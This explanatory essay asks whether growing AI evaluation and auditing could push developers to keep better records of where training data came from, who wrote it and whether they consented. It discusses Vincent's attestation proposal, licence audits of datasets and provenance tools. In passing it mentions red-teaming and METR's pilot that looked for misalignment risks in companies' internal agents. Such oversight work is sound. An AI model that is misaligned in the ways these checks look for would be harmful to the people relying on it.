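# Can the growth of AI evaluation and auditing improve the provenance, attribution and consent of training data?

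## How AI models get their data and how they are tested

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get their abilities from data. A model's developer, the organisation that trains it, runs text, images and code through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it predicts that material well. A model's training data is everything it learns from in this way, at any stage. Its contributors are the people and organisations whose work or judgment ends up in that data. Most of them were not writing with chatbots in mind.

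Testing a model takes data too: tasks, reference answers, and human judgments of output quality. Developers try to keep this evaluation data separate from the training data, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to do the task. Since 2024, testing has grown into a field with its own non-profits, government institutes and, at least nominally, billion-dollar budgets, but records of what models were trained on are still poor.

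### From web crawl to finished model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. For a large model, this happens over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token, so developers could use almost any writing they could get.

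Much of the training data for AI models came from web crawls, in which a program follows links and copies the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has archived the web since the late 2000s and provides the copies for free. Books were another big source. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on a filtered version of Common Crawl, pages that Reddit users had linked to, English Wikipedia, and two collections of books whose contents OpenAI did not list.

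After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do both. Developers pay people to write good answers for the model to imitate and to compare pairs of its outputs, then train it further to favour the kind of output people preferred. At first, almost any careful reader could do this work. As models improved, developers wanted doctors, lawyers and chemists, whom companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale now recruit. Someone has to pay these people, so their identities are known, unlike those of the people who wrote most pretraining text.

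Some post-training data comes from machines. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers automatically, and the model then learns from its own successful attempts. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is material that another model produced. This data comes indirectly from people's writing, because the model that produced it also learned from that writing, but it doesn't identify the writers.

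### The held-out test set, and what scraping did to it

Machine learning's reliance on material of unknown origin is recent. Until around 2018, most practical systems used supervised learning, which means they learned from labelled examples, such as photographs with the name of the object or emails marked as spam or not. A team would gather examples, get people to label them, set some aside at random as a held-out test set, train the model on the rest, and then score it on the test set.

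MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues assembled in the 1990s, is the textbook example of splitting data into training and test sets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had gathered the digits from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. LeCun and colleagues mixed digits from the two groups, put 60,000 images in the training set and 10,000 in the test set, and made sure that nobody's handwriting appeared in both.

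If a model would classify a share p of all digits from this source correctly, its score on n independent test items estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 10,000 items and a true accuracy of 99%, that is about a tenth of a percentage point, though the real uncertainty is somewhat larger because digits by the same writer resemble each other. The formula is useful only if the test items came from the same process as the cases the model will later be used on and played no part in training. A team that had run the labelling itself knew both of these things, so it did not need to investigate where its test data came from.

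Contributors did not necessarily benefit from this. Researchers often paid for labels by the piece on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, frequently at low rates, and some projects used clicks and ratings that people had left for other reasons. But a team with its own labellers could go back to them for new examples whenever it wanted a fresh test set.

Web scraping gave developers no way to go back to the people who wrote the text and ask for more of an especially useful kind, and those people usually did not know that a developer had their work. Academic researchers had long treated Common Crawl as a free resource, and companies did the same when they built commercial products. Developers can still hold back some web pages from training and measure how well a model predicts them. That measurement is little help in judging whether the model's medical advice is sound, because web pages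 are not labelled for that task. Someone has to build the evaluation data separately, from other people's work.

Scraping also lost information about provenance, attribution and consent. Suppose a nurse explained a drug interaction on a public forum in 2015 and the post reached a model through a crawl. Provenance is the record of the post's site and author, the terms on which the crawler took it, and any changes made to it along the way. Attribution can mean naming the nurse among the people whose work went into the model. It can also mean estimating how much the post changed the model's answers about that drug, which is a hard statistical problem. Consent is the nurse's agreement to this particular use, and neither a licence from the forum nor the nurse's lack of objection counts as agreement.

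### Evaluations, benchmarks and audits

Evaluation, in its simplest sense, means measuring what a model does or can do. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, uses the word more broadly to include user studies, auditing and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). Another form of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers reuse to compare models.

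An audit examines the developer as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe it as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to let others trust that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For the most advanced models, they want auditors who are independent and can see non-public information. They grade these audits on four levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of one system that relies heavily on what the company provides, and it is the most that current audits achieve. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it, but an auditor needs access to the company, which also holds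 any records of training data.

Most testing starts with the developer's own staff. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, explains that internal teams usually assess a model's capabilities and then whether its safeguards work, and that outsiders may complement either step. At an October 2024 workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company used outsiders in three ways: it recruited red-teamers, brought in specialists for particular risks (including government institutes), and supported independent research on evaluation methods.

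Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both examined models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found in those tests. Other evaluators include non-profits such as METR and Transluce, and commercial firms such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for its clients. In *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026), the benchmark consortium MLCommons has announced a service of private benchmarks, with practice tests for developers still adjusting a model and official tests for results they can show to others.

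The networks of paid experts that supply post-training also supply evaluation. Judging an answer about a drug dose takes someone who knows the right dose. OpenAI's HealthBench, for instance, scores health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote.

### How much testing has grown

Research on evaluation grew first, and its growth has already slowed. NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions grew exponentially for three years, then rose about 10% in 2025, from 1,820 to 1,995. By NeurIPS's count, 84% of the papers the track accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. For 2026, the organisers renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets, and NeurIPS (2026) began requiring dataset authors to file machine-readable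 information on how they created their data.

Government institutes have moved in the same direction. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explains the new name as a shift of focus to the science behind evaluations. The document is the network's first guidance of this kind and is meant for outside evaluators. AISI (2026) also notes the "growing ecosystem" of these evaluators.

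In July 2026 NIST, the government agency that once collected the handwritten digits, launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on held-out data. NIST keeps this data private so that the test items do not leak into training sets. The first three tasks are in image analysis.

The larger changes of 2026 concern access to the companies themselves. In January Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes audits and studies standards for them but does not conduct any. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the institute had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of operations. A month later METR began a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to look for misalignment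 risks from AI agents they use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

Much larger sums followed in September, when Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training and talk to the staff who build it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the companies "expect to invest" $1 billion or more each over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the stronger word "committing". Most of the money is still to come, and Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. By mid-October,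 after several developers had pledged to the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators, a METR team had started to receive employee-like access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

It is harder to show that independent testing has grown at the same rate. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race to become the evaluators whom companies and the White House will trust, and reports that some officials and executives consider the existing groups too close to the companies they would police. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, though people move between METR and those companies. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 38% of its 2025 revenue came from donations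 by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and none came from AI developers as organisations.

By November the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, had twelve members and was calling for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of those members are entangled with the industry and with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists goes further in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), arguing that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because government institutes also test models, but developers do usually decide which outside evaluators get access.

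For training data, what evaluators examine matters more than who pays them. Curi notes that parts of today's evaluation practice grew out of efforts to market new models with coding and mathematics scores, and quotes Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, criticising a "performance-only view of the world". The newer programmes look well beyond performance, but their stated subjects are still the behaviour of models and the safety practices of companies. Accenture's team will red-team models and test safeguards, and METR's pilot looked for misalignment. Neither programme set out to establish whose work a model learned from, or on what terms. Can the demand for trustworthy tests, and the money and access it has brought, get developers to recover or create the records of origin, authorship and permission that they did not keep when they scraped the web?

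## The argument that evaluation can repair data records

Nick Vincent argues in *The AI "Evaluation Crisis" Is an Opportunity to Get Data Flow Right* (29 April 2026) that developers who want people to believe their test results will have to build the relationships with contributors that they skipped when they scraped the web. Vincent is a computer scientist who writes Data Leverage, a newsletter about the bargaining power of people whose data AI companies use. An earlier post, *Attestation across the AI Supply Chain* (8 April), describes the records that this could produce. It also explains that evaluation is the most likely place to start because the field has far more money and attention than campaigns for training-data records.

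### How better tests could lead to better records

Vincent treats the claim that a model is good at medicine as a claim that its answers come close to a reference set of human judgments. A developer selling to hospitals, law firms or banks therefore needs fresh questions, people to judge the answers, and some way to show that those people were qualified. It can't scrape these, so it has to find the people, agree terms with them and keep track of what they did.

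Vincent expects evaluation to become something like Wikipedia or the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, with people writing questions, arguing over answers and keeping a history of the argument. Firms such as Mercor would run the commercial version, and projects such as Weval would run the communal one. Both would have records of who contributed what. Developers have less need of such contributors in mathematics and programming, where checking is often automatic.

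The argument so far concerns test data, but it could extend to training data in two ways. First, developers may train on old tests. A hard question with an expert's marking criteria is good material to learn from, and a developer has little reason to keep a test out of training once it is out of date. Vincent suspects that some of the most valuable training documents of 2027 will be the tests of 2026, and their records could be kept when they are reused. Second, once customers are used to a signed statement of who tested a model, they may want one about who supplied its training data, particularly if both come in the same format.

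Reuse helps only with new commissioned work. It doesn't help the nurse with the forum post, because no test requires anyone to find out who wrote it. Evaluation can help the nurse only if customers, regulators or auditors start asking about the rest of the training data.

Vincent argues that people who can test a model's answers still have reason to ask about its training data, because testing a general-purpose model thoroughly costs too much. Testing 1,000 cases in each of 30 medical specialties, with 10 physicians each spending half an hour on every case, would take 300,000 reviews, or 150,000 hours. At $200 an hour, it would cost $30 million to test one version of one model in one profession. Knowing that doctors wrote some of the training data would be a cheaper but rougher sign of quality.

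The sum is less daunting than it looks. According to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Health, which Vincent quotes, 260 physicians gave feedback on outputs over 600,000 times across 30 areas. So one developer has already collected twice as many judgments, though each may not have taken half an hour. Cost is a bigger obstacle when evaluation has to cover many professions and frequent releases. At the same rate, evaluating five versions a year in each of twenty fields would cost $3 billion a year. Vincent also acknowledges that it is only an assumption that records of a model's inputs would predict its quality, even in some fields.

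### Five premises

Vincent does not set the argument out step by step. Its conclusion is that demand for evaluation and auditing can improve the provenance, attribution and consent of training data, and to get there it needs five premises. The division and the wording here are not Vincent's:

1. Trustworthy evaluation needs records of data.
2. Those who demand audits will ask about training data.
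3. Outsiders can check statements about training data.
4. Developers will disclose their data in spite of secrecy and legal risk.
5. Records improve contributors' credit, control or pay.

The argument could partly fail. If evaluators care only about test data, the doctors whom Mercor recruits will get good records but the nurse will get none. If nobody can check a statement about training data, a careless developer can make the same statement as a careful one. Even complete and accurate records might not give contributors more credit, control or money. The argument might still hold without the premise about trustworthy evaluation, because customers or lawmakers could want records of training data for other reasons, such as copyright.

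### What an attestation is

The records Vincent has in mind are attestations, which are signed, checkable statements about who contributed or examined what, in what role and under what process. A cryptographic signature lets anyone confirm who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Signed content credentials for images and video already work this way. A signature doesn't show that the statement is true, so an attestation also needs evidence and the name of whoever checked it.

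Developers already publish some information about their data, but these disclosures need not be signed or checkable. A model card, a short document describing a model, might list the training data as "publicly available data", but readers can do very little with that description. A certificate records an assessor's decision that a product or company meets a standard. An attestation can supply the facts for that decision without judging whether the standard is met.

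An attestation also does not explain an output, though Vincent admits that people could confuse the two. A signed record that a cardiologist's chapter was in the training data does not show whether the chapter affected a particular answer, or whether the answer is right.

### A medical example

Vincent sketches four types of attestation, all with the same twelve fields. Two fields give the version of the format and the type of record, and a third gives the subject, such as a dataset or a model version. Then come the attester, who makes the statement; the contributor, whose work it concerns; the claim itself; the evidence; and the verifier. The rest hold the date, links to other records, signatures, and a note of which details are public and which only auditors may see. The example is invented:

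| Record | Signer | Claim | Evidence | Verifier | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training contribution | Medical publisher | A licensed collection for pretraining includes a physician's peer-reviewed chapter on cardiology | Chapter number, licence number | Outside auditor | Training run, model version |
| Evaluation record | Evaluation organisation | A practising physician reviewed 100 outputs across 10 health tasks | Sample size, hours, report number | Independent third-party process | Report, model |
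| Output provenance | Company that runs the model | This version of the model produced this answer | Digital fingerprint of the request, model version | The company's own signing key | Model, evaluation report, training record |
| Downstream use | Maker of a health app | The maker used a named model to write the app's code and documentation | Build number, model version | Log of the build process | An output of the model |

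Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to recommend the app to patients. It can trace the app's record to an output of the model, and that output to the version of the model that produced it. It can then look up every evaluation and training record with that version number. The hospital would learn that a physician with 20 years' experience spent 100 hours reviewing 100 answers, and that the model was trained on at least one licensed chapter on cardiology. It would not learn what else was in the training data, because each training record covers one contribution and no field gives the share of the data that has a record.

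The sketch also has two smaller faults. It has no field for a record's own number, so the hospital could not look up the training record that the output record links to. The app's record contains one model's name but links to another model's output. Both faults are easy to fix, and Vincent calls these toy examples and expects fuller specifications to replace them.

A more serious gap is that the record doesn't show the author's consent. Vincent first describes a training contribution in words, with a doctor attesting to having written a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in training. In the worked-out record, the publisher signs instead, the only evidence of permission is a licence number, and the only reference to the doctor is the credential "MD". A publisher that had licensed the chapter without asking its author could sign the same record.

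Other designs do include consent. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, draws on the documents of four urban-planning projects to propose a "Participation Ledger" for public-sector AI. Its entries record how organisers recruited and paid people, what those people consented to, and what limits apply to reuse. They also link each contribution to the change it led to and to a test that others can rerun on later versions. Mushkani objects that ordinary supply-chain attestations protect the history of a file but cannot record what a participant's contribution did. The ledger suits workshops, where organisers can ask people for their terms, better than web crawling, which collects old forum posts without asking anyone.

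### Signatures instead of fences

Site owners who want to keep their text out of models often try to block scrapers with technical barriers, legal threats or even deliberately corrupted data. Text is hard to protect this way because copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Under Vincent's proposal, people could still read the text, but the ability to make a signed claim that a model learned from it by agreement would be scarce.

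If the medical publisher leaves its cardiology chapter open on the web, a rival developer can scrape it and train a model that learns the same cardiology. But the rival can't make the publisher sign, so it has to pay for the signature if hospitals insist on one. The publisher could still let researchers use the chapter for free.

If hospitals don't insist, the rival gets the chapter without paying. Vincent therefore wants to keep some blocking and some licensing rules, because writers and publishers have little reason to negotiate with developers who will take the text anyway.

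### Where demand could come from

Vincent names five possible sources of demand for attestations. Regulators could require them in a few high-stakes fields. Public bodies and companies could write them into purchasing contracts. Insurers could ask for them before covering a risk. Consumers could prefer products that have them. Developers could use them against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. A customer could then check the signature on an output to confirm that it came from the original model. Vincent thinks real demand from any one of these sources would be enough to support a market.

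That depends on which records they demand. A developer worried about copying can sign its outputs without revealing anything about its training data. Even if it does, as Vincent concedes, many customers would switch to a cheaper copy that was just as good. A regulator worried about bad medical advice might be content with evaluation records, but neither those nor signed outputs would help the nurse.

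### Will buyers care?

Perhaps nobody will ask for attestations. People choose AI products mainly for the quality of the answers, the price and the speed, and if they consider nothing else, attestations will change little. Vincent grants this, but replies that companies and public bodies have more bargaining power than consumers and are more likely to care. If they do not care either, the plan would have to rely on regulation, insurance or agreements among developers.

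OpenAI counted the physicians involved in ChatGPT Health in its announcement, evidently because it thought their involvement would help sell the product. But those physicians reviewed outputs, so the count is in effect an unsigned evaluation record. It is not evidence that patients wonder whose textbooks were in the training data. A badge might not hold their attention either. According to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-05-19* (2026), a record of a meeting at the web-standards body, researchers studying how to show provenance information on software sites found that users at all levels of expertise tended to disengage when they saw simple labels such as "verified".

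The US government is a large buyer and has listed what it wants from vendors. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to request four things when they buy a language model: an acceptable-use policy, resources for users, a channel for feedback, and a card describing the model, the system or the data. A vendor can therefore meet the last request without supplying a card on its data. Agencies may also ask for features that show the provenance of outputs. The memo, which aims to keep ideological bias out of models, does not tell agencies to ask whether the developer had permission to use its training data.

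A draft clause for federal contracts covers rights in data more fully, though only the government's own. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain that the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, proposed in June 2026 to forbid contractors to train models on government data. The draft sets separate terms for four supplier roles, including model developer and system integrator. A chain of attestations would need similar terms for each role, because each supplier would have to get records from the one before. However, Pullin and colleagues list no duty to show that a developer had permission to use anyone else's work.

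Critics of the federal approach have asked for more, and one of them, writing in Lawfare in March 2026, called for transparency about how developers sourced their data. The reason was again bias, since a model that learns mostly from politically polarised sources will give polarised answers. An agency could use a list of websites to check whether the sources were polarised, without asking what the sites' authors had agreed to.

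Insurers have a better reason to ask about permission. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that if an AI system plagiarises content, its creator, developer or even user could face a copyright lawsuit. In Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026), Bryan Boyle of the insurer MSIG USA points to new questions that some underwriters ask at renewal, including about "data usage and sourcing". In the same article, Michael von Gablenz of Munich Re says adding questions is not enough and describes new ways of pricing the risk.

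Other accounts suggest that such questions are far from routine. Sellers reports in *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that British insurers have no consistent set of questions about clients' use of AI. One broker told Sellers that their core concern is staff who enter sensitive information into public chatbots. An interviewee in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion for cover. Ross (2026) reported for S&P Global that traditional insurers were backing away from AI risks altogether, which would leave them with no policies to attach conditions to.

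The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, comes closer to what Vincent describes, because it ties insurance to a standard for AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make clients take certain steps to get certified. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* reproduces the 49 controls in the standard's January 2026 version. These cover customers' data, leaks, harmful outputs and checks on vendors, and one is to keep model cards and datasheets on file. None requires a company to establish where a model's training data came from.

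AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists changes in "data sources, data rights" among the events that should prompt a bank to reassess an AI system. This could lead a bank to ask its supplier about data permissions, but only if the bank can tell that the data sources or rights have changed.

People who buy data, as opposed to models, do want to know where it came from. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) describes rising demand for data with verified quality, rights and provenance. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, has developed a cross-industry specification for provenance records, which is now going through a standards body, according to Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*. Sellers still have to repeat the same checks because one data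 market may not accept another's audit. A shared format like Vincent's could spare them that expense. But this demand comes from the trade in data and would exist even if nobody audited models.

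## What provenance means and what a record of it contains

A buyer who asks for a dataset's provenance might get a single web address or a full history of every item in it. Researchers also differ on what the word covers. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a dataset's original source and creation. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also includes licences and general characteristics, such as languages and topics. Licences belong in a provenance record because a text rarely shows the terms on which someone obtained it. Languages and topics matter less, since anyone with the text can work them out.

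A full record of an item's origin, authorship, terms and changes has seven parts. For the nurse's forum post, with invented details, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Address of the forum thread, and of the crawl archive that held the copy |
| Creator | The nurse's username |
| Dates | Posted in 2015, crawled in 2019, added to a dataset in 2022 |
| Licence or terms | The forum's terms of use on the day of the crawl |
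| Re-licensing | An open licence from the research group that published the dataset, then a different one from a company that filtered it |
| Processing | Removal of links and the nurse's signature; deletion of two near-identical copies |
| Later uses | The datasets and model versions that included the post |

The re-licensing entry matters because a developer who downloads the dataset usually sees only the last license label. The list of later uses makes it possible to trace forward from a post with a dangerous error to the models trained on it. Even a complete record would not show that the nurse agreed to any of the steps it lists.

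Provenance is separate from quality, so medical advice can be bad even with a perfect record of its source, or good when its author is unknown. Knowing that a nurse wrote the post may make what it says more credible, but someone still has to check the advice. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) leave data quality out of *Tracing the Data Trail*, their survey of provenance research, because they think it needs its own survey.

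Authenticity, by contrast, concerns whether an item is what it appears to be, such as an unaltered photograph from a particular camera. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) therefore treat tools that certify content separately from standards for documenting datasets. An authentic photograph can still be included in a training set without the photographer's permission.

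A general description such as "publicly available data" is not provenance either, because nobody could use it to find the nurse's post, the forum or the terms.

### The audit of 1,800 datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning experts, traced more than 1,800 text datasets for fine-tuning (a part of post-training) to find out how much of this information survives. Its published audit, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), reports that popular hosting sites omitted licences more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%.

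To trace a dataset's licence, annotators first gathered every licence statement they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, in the academic paper, and in any larger collection that contained the dataset. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. Finally, they sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required credit, or required adaptations to carry the same terms ("share-alike"). If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

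The breakdown by site comes from the 2023 preprint, so its figures are provisional. On each site, between 69% and 72% of the 1,858 datasets had no licence listed, and the annotators' search reduced this to 30.7%. The sites' licence labels differed from the annotators' for about 46% to 65% of the datasets, mostly because a site had a blank where the annotators had found a licence. Contradictions were less common but still serious. Of the 432 datasets with non-commercial or academic-only terms, Hugging Face labelled 122 as open to commercial use. Mahari and colleagues suspect that people who uploaded data often confused its licence with the licence for the code.

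After the audit, 570 datasets still had no known licence. The annotators had to accept the creators' statements without verifying them. Many creators had compiled text that other people wrote, and a compiler's licence does not show that the compiler had any rights to the text. In the preprint, the creators of 7% of the datasets did not identify the web pages they had drawn on. A developer could learn from the audit what a dataset's compiler allowed, but usually not what someone like the nurse had allowed.

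### What happens to licences downstream

The audit is a baseline for 2023 and 2024. Most of the newer measurements come from a team at Queen's University in Canada, which tracks licences from datasets to models to applications. These measurements do not suggest that labelling has improved much. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag, although that count covers the whole site and the earlier audit covered popular fine-tuning data.

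For their own study they traced 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. Of these chains, 62.3% had at least one link with no declared licence. This figure can't be compared directly with the 70% from the audit, because a popular dataset appears in many chains. ImageNet-1K, a collection of images with no declared licence, reached 1,709 applications. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence was trained on data without one. Better records for a small number of old datasets would therefore repair many chains.

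Restrictions rarely survived from dataset to application. Where every link had a licence, permissive terms survived in 95.1% of cases, but each category with stronger conditions survived in less than 7%. Share-alike terms survived in 739 of 15,678 chains. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 1.6 million models, found that 35.5% of steps from model to application removed restrictive clauses. When a label is missing, someone building an application cannot learn from it what the dataset's creators wanted. The missing label does not prove that anyone broke the law, because it is unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.

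A dataset with a correct licence label may still lack the documents that the licence requires. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found the licence text in only 36 of 1,015 datasets with such labels, and both the text and the notice in only 23. Among applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. The design of the sites may partly explain the difference, since GitHub users usually add a licence file, while Hugging Face users choose a licence in a description field.

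All these chains come from a small, unusually open part of the field. The team checked 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% had any training dataset listed.

### Gaps in researchers' own datasets

Academic researchers have fewer commercial secrets to protect, but their records have gaps too. Wu and colleagues reviewed 238 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023. In 136 of them, the researchers used existing data, and they often described this with words like "collecting" that did not show whether they had downloaded, scraped or requested it. Many also left out how they had filtered it. Provenance was straightforward in the 72 papers whose researchers gathered data directly from people or the environment.

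Paid work was not always well documented either. Of 41 papers that used crowd workers, 13 did not name the platform, so a reader could not look into the working conditions. Wu and colleagues write that they found no licence for the data in 36 papers, but their table gives 30.

Many of the researchers did not attach a datasheet, a standard set of answers about how and why someone made a dataset. The share that did rose from 48% in 2021 to 62% in 2022, then fell to 53% in 2023. These are minimum figures, because the reviewers looked only at what researchers had submitted with the paper. The machine-readable information that NeurIPS has required since 2026 should make gaps easier to spot, but a researcher can still fill in a field with a vague answer such as "collected from the web".

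### Tools for keeping records

The main tools differ in what they attach a record to:

| Tool | Attached to | Captures | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets and data cards | A whole dataset | Purpose, contents, collection, processing, suitable uses, upkeep | The history of each item |
| W3C PROV | Anything from a sentence to a database | The steps that produced it and who was responsible | Licences, unless the user adds them |
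| C2PA credentials | A media file | A signed history of its origin and edits | Most ordinary text on the web |
| OriginBlame | One record in a training dataset | Authors, source file, licence, year | The processing steps in between |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, and Google researchers followed in 2022 with data cards, which are more structured summaries. Both are meant for people to read, which becomes impractical when a developer combines hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues therefore generate "Data Provenance Cards", which list sources, creators and licences in a form that a program can search and can join when datasets are merged.

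PROV, which the W3C published in 2013, is a general vocabulary for describing something's history as a graph. The graph contains entities, such as a file; activities, such as filtering; and agents, such as a person or company. For the nurse's post, it would show that a crawl used the forum page and generated an archived copy, and that a filter then used that copy and generated an entry in a dataset. PROV can represent long chains of processing well, but someone has to record each step.

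C2PA, a specification from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, defines signed content credentials for images, video, audio and some documents. It helps a photographer whose camera supports it, but not the nurse whose post the forum published in 2015 as plain text with no signature.

*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) works at a much finer scale. A developer adds one instruction at the point where a program writes each record into the training data. The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the record's exact content, and links it to a source file whose authors and licence are known. The developer can later look up a record's authors or find every record linked to one author.

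Xue tested provenance tracking on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia. Tracking slowed data preparation by 1.3% to 4.0% in one common software framework and by 2.1% to 19.0% in another, and storage grew to between 1.23 and 1.33 times its normal size. On source code from the Linux operating system, the slowdown was at most 1% in the first framework but reached 41.2% in the second, because code files are quick to process and tracking takes up a larger share of the time. Tracking does not slow the training run, which is far more expensive than data preparation.

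In return, developers can remove much less data when someone withdraws. In a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia records, one contributor had worked on 99. If that contributor withdrew, a developer with provenance records only for the whole dataset would have to discard all 10,000 or do nothing. However, another contributor, a program called InternetArchiveBot that mainly repairs dead links, had worked on 7,953. OriginBlame passes on whatever list of contributors it receives and can't distinguish writers from bots.

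Finding someone's records also doesn't undo their effect on a model already trained on them. Xue tried to make a small model forget three contributors' material. The model could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the relevant answers from partial prompts after Xue used OriginBlame's lists with the more effective of two methods.

### Adding records afterwards

OriginBlame has to run while a developer assembles a dataset, so users cannot add provenance to datasets they already have. Xue lists this as a limitation. The only option for existing datasets is to reconstruct their history, which two groups have recently done with some success.

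Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, studied 1.45 million problems, mostly in mathematics, that developers use for post-training with automatically checked answers. They put the datasets in order of release and searched for exact copies of each problem. For problems without exact copies, they used software to find similar wording and checked the matches by hand. If too many problems remained unmatched, they looked for missing sources and started again. They traced over 99.7% of the problems to 20 original sources.

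In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the papers, web pages and code repositories for 83 popular post-training datasets, identify the datasets that had gone into them, and repeat the process for those. People checked the uncertain cases. The resulting family tree had 430 datasets and 971 links. It leaves out any source that the documentation doesn't mention, and it shows where datasets came from but not where each item in them came from.

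These results are encouraging for widely copied material with public originals. In Huang and colleagues' study, an "original source" is something like a book, a competition or a website. The method might therefore trace the nurse's post to the forum, but it would not recover the nurse's name or the forum's 2015 terms of use. It also requires access to the data, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

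### Three hard cases

A merged dataset can have several incompatible licences. The creators of MineDojo, a collection about the video game Minecraft, combined material from YouTube, Reddit and a wiki with share-alike terms, and put new licences on the result. Models can have the same problem. The popular language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled with a permissive licence, but Jewitt and colleagues found that nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three have share-alike terms.

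When parts of a dataset have different licences, a record with room for only one is bound to mislead, so it should list the licence of every part as well as the label on the whole. The Data Provenance Initiative's rule of taking the strictest licence is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help when two share-alike licences each require the combined dataset to be released under their own terms. A good record can show that conflict, and the developer then has to drop one part or get permission.

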